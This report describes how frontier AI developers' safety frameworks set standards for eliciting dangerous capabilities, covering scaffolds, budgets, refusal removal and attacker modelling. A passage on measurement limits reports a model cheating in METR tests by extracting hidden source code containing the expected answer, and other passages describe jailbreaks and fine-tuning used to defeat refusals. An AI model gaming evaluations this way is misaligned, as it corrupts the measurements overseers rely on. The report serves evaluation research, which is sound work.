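# Elicitation standards in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

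## What an elicitation standard is and why frameworks need one

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models commits to testing those models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if it finds them. Test results depend a good deal on the testers' methods. The same model can fail a task when given a plain request but pass it when given better instructions, tools and a few more hours. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. An elicitation standard is the wording in a framework that specifies how much of this work the developer must do before concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

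METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their policies before the AI summit it hosted in November, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to monitor how close their models came to those thresholds, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments contain no rule on how hard a company must try to draw out a model's abilities before deciding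 whether the model has crossed a threshold.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a framework and finds a commitment on elicitation in seven of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The other five are Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. Six more companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, had published no framework when METR compiled its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The documents also change quickly. An index kept by METR shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own. The wording now has legal weight in California, where Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply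 with it.

### From threat model to safeguards

OpenAI's model Astra is a convenient example because the company publicly took it through the whole procedure in under a month, in August and September 2026.

The procedure starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what an AI model would have to contribute. Or they can start from what models can do and project how people could misuse them.

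The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is the level of ability at which the threat becomes real enough to require safeguards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two ways a model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

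The developer then runs evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common kinds. A developer can compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe. It can test the model for a particular skill that experts think is a bottleneck for attackers, such as laboratory technique in the case of biological weapons. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by giving novices access to the model and measuring how much further they get than novices without it.

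On August 7 OpenAI announced that, after a few days of preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This was enough for OpenAI to isolate the testing environments, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Testing continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor. In expert-led tests the model also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

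A developer can still release a model that is over the threshold if it separately judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards did, and according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

Astra was an easy case for elicitation because a working attack proves that the model can build one. A failed attempt proves much less, since the model may have the ability but have refused, misread the instructions, lacked a tool or run out of time. A handful of successes can therefore show that a model is above the threshold, but a finding that it is below assumes that the methods the testers did not try would also have failed. If that assumption is wrong, a model that needs extra safeguards may go without them, because the rest of the procedure does not apply to models found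 to be below the threshold.

This gives the developer an incentive to elicit capabilities weakly, because doing so is cheaper and tends to produce the result that is less expensive to act on. METR (2024) raised a closely related worry in an early example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, warning that developers who revise their tests after a model crosses a threshold may face intense pressure to construct new ones that give the result they want. Outsiders also have trouble checking how thorough a developer's elicitation was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the published reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3, and found that none gave full details of its elicitation procedures or specified what result would have falsified its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

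### The means of elicitation

The UK's AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training, and cites research in which the gains matched those from five to twenty times more training computation. The main means are these:

- Removing refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a refusal in a test looks like a failure even when the model knows the answer. Testers therefore keep a version that seldom refuses. The Frontier Model Forum defends the practice on the ground that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals, with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safety training) or with basic fine-tuning.
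- Prompting, meaning better instructions. A prompt can tell the model to plan first, to split the task into parts, or to follow a worked example.
- Fine-tuning, which is a short course of further training on material like the task. It changes the model itself, so it needs access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or to a fine-tuning service. METR considers it especially relevant where users can fine-tune the model, and as a guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights.
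- Tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet.
- Scaffolds. A scaffold is software that runs the model in a loop: the model proposes a step, the software carries it out and feeds back the result, and the model proposes the next one. More elaborate scaffolds have several copies of the model criticise each other's work.
- Repeated attempts. If a model succeeds one time in ten, twenty independent tries give it an 88% chance of at least one success. This helps only someone who can recognise the success. With a software exploit that is easy, since it either runs or it doesn't; with a laboratory protocol it may take an expert.
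- Inference budget, the computation, time or money that the model may spend on a task. If the budget runs out halfway, the test has measured the budget. METR's 2024 protocol sets a floor for it: at least twice what it would cost to pay a human for the same work.

The means interact. For example, scaffolds and repeated attempts use tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so a test with an excellent scaffold but a small token budget may show little of what the scaffold can do.

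More effort does not automatically produce a more accurate result. METR's protocol has someone read the transcripts of failed runs to find out whether the model lacked the ability or failed because of a broken tool or a badly written task. This takes judgement, and METR's guide to its evaluation resources warns that testers will overestimate the model if they dismiss too many failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they mistake a fixable failure for a real limit.

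### What a model did, could do, and will do for someone

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The measured result is what the model did in a particular test with a particular set-up. The attainable level is what the same model could do with more or better elicitation. The yield is what a given actor, such as a lone amateur, a criminal group or the developer's own engineers, could get out of the model.

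The scoring method in METR's protocol shows how far a model's measured result can be from the level it could attain. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled human, from a few minutes to about a month, with each level four times as long as the one before. The model's average success rates on the levels add up to a number L, which the formula H = 4^L / 60 converts into a time horizon in hours. In one of METR's examples, a model completes all of the shortest tasks, 94% and 80% of those on the next two levels, half of the tasks that take one to four hours, and a tenth of the day-long ones. This gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

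Suppose (the numbers from here on are invented) that another team writes a better scaffold, which raises the success rate on day-long tasks from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else. L rises to 3.84 and the horizon doubles to 3.4 hours. If the capability threshold were three hours, the first team would report the model well below it and the second would report the same model above it. METR's answer is for the developer to measure a score, adjust it for what further elicitation or scaling could add, and compare only the adjusted score with the threshold.

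What an actor gets from a model can never exceed the attainable level, but it can easily exceed what the developer measured. According to the AI Security Institute, actors differ in their skill at elicitation, in the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their access to computing power. The result also depends on access restrictions and safeguards. In the Astra tests, OpenAI's published cyber scores came from a configuration with special access for security work, and a customer using the default product would get less. OpenAI also found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which is evidence of what an outsider would obtain but hardly any evidence of what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes "maximal capability evaluations",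 which test the model's abilities, from "safeguard evaluations", which test what remains within reach once the protections are in place.

### The four questions

Anyone who writes an elicitation standard has to settle four questions, or else leave them to whoever runs the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum would calibrate elicitation effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. Other possible benchmarks are the best that anyone can do and the best that the developer can do. The choice matters most where there is no adversary. OpenAI had to guard against two pathways to severe cyber harm from Astra: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It noted that the second applies inside the company as well as outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes internal deployment as the stage at which employees use a model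 for practical work. Those employees may have better scaffolds and larger budgets than any attacker in the threat model.

An elicitation standard can require fine-tuning or rule it out, and it can set an inference budget or leave it unspecified. If a standard requires good scaffolds but sets no budget, a tester can meet it with a very short run. The methods a standard should include also depend on how the model is released. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune the model. Someone is bound to do so, and tests without fine-tuning don't cover that case.

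Elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a model's release, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach at launch may come within reach months later. An elicitation standard therefore needs to specify the period its results cover. A developer can test with today's techniques and treat the result as valid for a limited time, or it can try to estimate what next year's techniques will add. Retesting works only if the developer can still act on the results, for example by withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall weights it has published.

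*How much margin is left for error?* Statistical confidence is only part of this. Under METR's protocol, a developer that needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold must repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or else treat the model as above. But the interval reflects only random variation between runs with one set-up, so a thousand runs with a poor scaffold would give a precise estimate that could still understate what the model can do. The margin for under-elicitation has to be added separately, and METR added it by setting a low threshold. In 2024 it was willing to call catastrophic harm unlikely only for models with a measured horizon of less than one hour, a bound it described as very conservative.

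The answers can partly make up for one another. A developer that tests only with today's public tools may still reach a sound conclusion if its margin is wide enough to cover next year's tools. If the margin is thin, the conclusion depends entirely on the quality of the elicitation. None of this helps if the wording is too loose to tell what the developer promised. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

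## How much scaffolds and budgets change a measured capability

Elicitation standards matter because a model's score can depend on how it is tested. On some tasks the score stays about the same, but on others, especially cyberattacks, testers can raise it a good deal just by letting the model run for longer.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale. Ten more points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten more on a test of general knowledge, so they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is the training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced score, divided by the training compute actually used. For example, suppose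 a model scores 40% on a test, and 60% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need five times as much training compute to score 60%, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

The gains, expressed as multiples of training compute, were estimated from results in other papers rather than from new experiments. Often these results allowed only a lower bound. If a small model with an enhancement beats a big model without it, the gain must be larger than the ratio between the two models' training compute. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 20.

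Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5. Telling a model to think step by step produced a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model choose the best produced a gain above 26, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, which means many more people could afford to enhance a frontier model than to train one.

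The measure doesn't carry over well from one task to another. Fine-tuning a raw text predictor to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on that task, but none on many other language benchmarks. The numbers are also old, and developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so testers can't get those gains again by adding them.

METR ran experiments in those years, putting a lot of work into improving agents on its own benchmarks. It beat many commercial scaffolds, some of which were worse than very basic ones. But this work achieved little compared with waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training.

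### Longer runs on cyber tasks

Much of the newer evidence concerns inference budgets, which evaluators cap to limit the cost of testing. Until late 2025, the caps seemed to have little effect on measured capability, because most models got stuck long before they ran out of tokens.

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular reported that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those usual in the field, while older models gained less. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran frontier models, some released in November 2025 and some earlier, on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold compressed the history of each run as it progressed.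 Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The last few points therefore cost much more than the earlier ones, but a run at AISI's 50-million-token limit still cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. The evaluators' main expense was repeating many tasks many times, which an attacker with one target doesn't need to do.

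AISI later restated the effect as a time horizon, here the length of task (in skilled human time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increases the estimated cyber horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, where the fitted trend for models released over the previous year is about 60% steeper.

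Token budgets affect measured capability partly because longer tasks take more tokens. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

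Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the compute a larger task ordinarily needs from the gain a model gets by using unusually large amounts of compute on a task of a given size. The essay expects much poorer returns from unusually heavy use, and illustrates this with an eightfold increase in compute that only doubles the time horizon. AISI's twentyfold increase multiplied the horizon by seven, a far better rate. This suggests that the 2.5-million-token cap had mostly been stopping models partway through work they could finish, so not all of the measured gain is extra ability from extra compute.

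### Where the curves flatten

If a model's score stops rising as the budget grows, testers have found roughly the best it can do with that method. If the score is still rising when they stop, they have only a lower bound. Testers can't distinguish these cases from one test at one budget. They need a curve showing the share of runs that produced a correct answer within each budget.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for seven benchmarks. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing data on two cyber benchmarks. In the main experiment, all models used the same simple scaffold and could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was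 right.

They counted a curve as still rising if, at the rate of the last doubling of the budget, a tenfold larger budget would add at least one percentage point. This is a low threshold, since a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling meets it. The table shows the average gain across models from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget tested. The cyber benchmarks have no comparable figure.

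| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Curve at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (71 short hacking tasks) | – | 50M | – | Rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | – | 100M | – | Rising for three of five models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | Rising for all six models |
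| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | Flat for the two oldest models, mostly rising for newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | Mostly flat |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | Flat for all six models |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget grew by only about a third. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add some nine points, nearly as much as on FrontierMath. AISI also reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table hardly shows this gain because it starts from the top of the usual range. SWE-Bench Pro, however, is close to flat at the top of its range, where nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points.

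Longer runs keep raising recent models' scores on cyberattack tasks and mostly do so in mathematics. They hardly change scores on medical questions, and software engineering falls somewhere in between. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. Evidence from cybersecurity fits this. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) worked out which completed runs would still have succeeded under a lower spending limit. On Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, success rose with the budget because the agents used the money to explore further and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, a set of defensive investigations, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement and often paid for more searches after the agent had overlooked the crucial piece of evidence.

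Newer models generally benefit more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, though gains in tokens per solution were less consistent. A budget large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, in which case comparing the two at that budget will understate progress. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the test.

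When a model's success rate stops rising with more tokens, a different method of using them may still raise it. HealthBench is the clearest case. Practically every run on it ended because the model kept resubmitting much the same answer, so more tokens produced more repetition. When McFadyen and colleagues instead divided the same total budget among ten fresh attempts and counted a success if any one of them succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%. A user would get these gains only if they could pick out the right answer.

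Fresh attempts raised FrontierMath results only slightly, from 62.5% to 65.3%. Each problem there needs one long stretch of work, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right and by 9 points when it wasn't. An attacker with a test copy of the target system gets this feedback from each attempt.

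### Scaffolds and fine-tuning

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether companies' coding products, which they put a lot of effort into, get far more out of a model than an evaluator's simple loop does. It compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. It also compares GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several next steps and other copies rate them.

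Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR then raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. So the steep gains on AISI's cyber tasks don't necessarily extend to software engineering.

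The comparison calls for some caution because companies build these products for a user who checks in from time to time, and METR ran them without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more work, though there was no user to respond. METR also thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might help moderately. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that a polished general-purpose scaffold would bring out much more ability.

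A scaffold can also lower the price of a result without improving it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a set-up in which Claude Fable 5 plans the work and hands it to copies of the cheaper Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that this gave 96% of Fable 5's solo performance on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, at 46% of the cost. A fixed budget could therefore cover about twice as many attempts.

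Fine-tuning can do more than prompting where the original training left a gap. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) compared Qwen3-14B, a small model with public weights, before and after fine-tuning on synthetic records of agents solving hacking challenges. On NYU CTF Bench, a capture-the-flag test, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. The original model reached only 3.0% with two attempts, and the fine-tuned one stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to five. The single-attempt gain is nearly fourfold, but it starts from a very low base and is weak evidence about a frontier model whose developer has already trained it heavily on similar work.

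### Teams of agents

The largest comparison of teams with single agents is ambiguous. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: separate agents whose results the system merged, agents under a coordinator, agents debating with one another, and a mixture of coordination and debate. The 260 configurations used the same tools and prompts and, as far as possible, the same compute.

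On financial analysis, a team under a coordinator scored 63% and a single agent 35%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In the run records for that game, teams spent effort on unnecessary steps. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could see, so only a third agent did necessary work. Financial research is easier to divide because several agents can search different sources at once. Teams also did slightly worse than a single agent on software engineering, and they generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), takes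 its title from this finding.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that, across four models and two tests of multi-step reasoning, a single agent nearly always matched or outperformed a team with the same compute. The researchers attribute this to information that can be lost each time one agent hands work to another.

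Both results hold compute roughly equal at a low level. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that Kim and colleagues matched their systems at an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, apparently without enforcing a limit on each run. AISI's cyber tests allow thousands of times more tokens. A developer trying to get as much as possible out of a model has no reason to hold compute equal, since a team of agents is a convenient way to use more. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that a multi-agent research system beat a single agent by over 90% on an internal test. Anthropic also reported that the system used about 15 times the tokens of an ordinary chat and owed most of its advantage to that extra compute.

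Large teams of agents do best on work that splits into pieces a computer can check. In August 2026 Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a harness that kept theorem statements and proofs in separate files and gave each theorem a plain-language description, so that agents could work in parallel and reuse one another's results. The run took eleven days, and Anthropic says its staff wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that by November a thousand agents running a newer model did the job in 30 hours. The model changed along with the size of the team, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but there is no sign that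 handovers between agents ruined the work, and Lean rejects a faulty proof whichever agent wrote it.

### What the measurements miss

Some of these tests are running out of hard tasks. A curve can flatten because the model has reached its limit or because it has solved all the tasks, and the graph looks the same in both cases. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that its suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for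 AI research as getting harder to measure.

Capable models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs, so more effort may not produce a more exact number.

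A small budget makes models look less useful than they are, but test tasks have the opposite effect because they are mostly easier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its agents did worse on messier ones. AISI says its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones, partly because they lack some security features. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Nobody has shown that the two errors are similar in size, so a tester can't assume they cancel out.

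Finally, published scaffolds and budgets may be well behind private ones. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold so that others could repeat the work, and they call their results a conservative lower bound. METR's comparison suggests that better prompts and tools alone may not raise such results much. Custom harnesses like the one for Fermat's Last Theorem could raise them more, and so could larger budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. The median researcher's use is spread over many different jobs, but $2,400 would pay for about 240 of the 50-million-token runs in AISI's March tests.

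## Matching the effort of a realistic attacker

Under an attacker-matching standard, evaluators must elicit as much capability from a model as the attacker in the threat model could. A few weeks of careful prompting may be enough to match a student with a subscription, but matching a funded weapons programme requires fine-tuning, custom software and a large inference budget, or a sound way to estimate what these would add. Anthropic had such a standard until early 2026, and Microsoft still has one.

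### Anthropic's clause

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, contained the elicitation clause, and version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes between versions 2.0 and 2.2, and elicitation is not among them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause has four sentences, which differ a lot in strength.

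The burden of proof was on Anthropic, which had to demonstrate that researchers could not get "sufficiently useful results" from the model on the relevant tasks. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and upgrade its safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic accepted that this could go on for a substantial period, with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold but that it could not rule out had crossed one. On paper, a test with poor elicitation counted against the developer, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the demonstration was good enough.

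The researchers were to have "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", so they did not need to match an attacker's resources. A team could use a tenth of those resources if its results supported an estimate of what the full amount would achieve. The policy gives no method for making that estimate and sets no limit on how far a team may extrapolate.

The clause also doesn't describe the attackers. Another part of the same assessment required Anthropic to map the most likely and consequential threat models, including the actors "if relevant". The nearest thing to a description of their means is a footnote about enhancements made after training, which covers techniques available to a "moderately resourced group" and excludes those that need confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

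The next sentence sets the firmest requirement. Because attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, Anthropic had to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. An outsider with access to the records could easily check whether the evaluators had such a version.

Anthropic promised only to "consider" how much scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting might improve performance. It could meet that commitment with a few paragraphs of reasoning about what a better scaffold could do, without building one.

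The clause ends by setting a minimum of basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and keeping refusals rare. Commercial models have usually had plenty of training in the first two, and an earlier part of the clause already covers removing refusals. The minimum does not include a scaffold, repeated attempts or an inference budget.

Anthropic had recently had this problem itself when it adopted this wording. When it reviewed its first year under the earlier policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in steps) and best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best). It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking such gaps. The new minimum would not have required best-of-N, even though practically any attacker can ask a question several times. A test without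 it therefore falls short of even a weak attacker's effort.

### Microsoft's clause and Meta's

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in February, states that the resources applied to elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. The wording has hardly changed since the first version (2025).

Microsoft calls for more ambitious elicitation methods than Anthropic did. Its evaluators are to either fine-tune the model on the capability being tested or prompt and scaffold it for that capability, for example with several agents, optimised prompts and whichever tools will maximise performance. They may choose just one of these approaches, although an attacker with stolen weights can use both. Microsoft also states no minimum level of effort.

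Microsoft's framework defines many of its risk levels by the skill of the actors a model could help. A model is high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it meaningfully helps someone with a science education to develop and deliver a known threat, or an expert with a PhD to develop and deliver a novel one. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the critical level by enabling a "well-resourced and expert actor" to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. Evaluators can therefore tell roughly how skilled an attacker they must imitate, but not how much the attacker can spend or how long the attacker can keep working.

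According to the text of Meta's framework that METR quoted in December 2025, Meta also tries to account for the tools and scaffolding a particular threat actor might use when it prepares a model for testing. It may also consider monetary costs and the actor's access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. These considerations can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. For example, if an attack requires a laboratory that the attacker can't access, Meta could give less weight to a capability its evaluators had found.

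OpenAI names an adversary too, but couples it with the best scaffolds available, which makes its clause a different kind of standard.

### Describing the attacker

An instruction to match "a realistic attacker" does not constrain evaluators until someone describes the attacker. The attributes that matter most for elicitation are money, skill, time, access to the weights and access to scaffolds. Two evaluators who make different assumptions about these can test the same model under the same clause and, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions.

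Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the fullest description of an attacker in these frameworks, but it no longer has an elicitation clause to which that description could apply. The policy has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons concerns individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, and a lone novice is the weakest case. The threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, concerns a well-resourced team.

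| | Lone novice (known weapons) | Well-resourced team (novel weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Not stated | Millions of dollars |
| Skill | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Support from recent PhDs from top-tier international programmes |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access to the model | Public products, or opportunistic theft of weights | Public products, or stolen and modified weights |
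| Scaffolds | Not stated | Not stated |

The two thresholds also differ in what the model has to contribute. A novice needs help with most of the work. The well-resourced team can already do much of it but lacks one of the few hundred leading specialists who could design a new agent. A model crosses this second threshold if it can stand in for that specialist, so that the team could take a weapon from design to dissemination and cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. An evaluator who asks beginners' questions will learn little about whether a model can do this. The test needs people who can recognise a good answer to a specialist's question, and enough time for them to work with the model as the team would.

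An attacker's budget matters a lot when attempts are cheap. A long run in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests cost about $10, so a novice with $1,000 could pay for 100 runs and a team with $1 million could pay for 100,000. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 independent runs, the novice has roughly a 10% chance of at least one success, and the team is practically certain of one. Evaluators who try ten times have a 1% chance of seeing the attack work, so they would probably report that the model can't do it.

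Skill is harder to estimate because attackers can use other people's work. A novice who could never write a good scaffold can download one, and can copy in a minute a jailbreak that an expert spent a month finding. So evaluators who simulate a novice should use the best tools a novice could obtain. They should make less use of expert judgement, such as noticing that the model has made a subtle mistake in a protocol, because that is harder for a novice to obtain.

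An attacker can fine-tune a model freely only with access to its weights, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework has an awkward gap in which attackers it protects weights against. Its most detailed list of attackers was in the part about protecting weights. The ASL-3 security standard, the stronger of the two Anthropic had fully specified, was to protect against criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques. It did not have to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or the ten or so non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic left these out on the grounds that further capability testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

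That testing followed the same procedure, including the footnote about a moderately resourced group. A state programme able to break into Anthropic could surely also build custom infrastructure. Read strictly, "realistic attackers" would include such a programme, and the evaluators would have to match its effort. But the footnote suggests a looser reading, under which Anthropic could exclude its strongest attackers from the security standard based on tests that didn't match their effort.

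In the same document, Anthropic's test of safeguards also referred to threat actors with "realistic access levels and resources". Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this criterion does not specify the number of hours, the level of access or what counts as a pass.

### The argument for the standard

The case for matching a realistic attacker's effort assumes that severe harm comes from people who misuse the model, that those people have limited resources, and that evaluators can reproduce what such resources would achieve or extrapolate to it from a smaller effort. If these assumptions hold and the evaluators fail to get a dangerous ability out of the model, attackers will fail too, and the developer can do without the extra safeguards.

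The argument also gives developers a reason to stop testing. If an ability emerges only after $50 million of elicitation, and nobody in the threat model has that much to spend, safeguards against it would burden ordinary users for no benefit. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defends proportionality in these terms, as a way to reserve the strictest safeguards for the models that pose the most risk.

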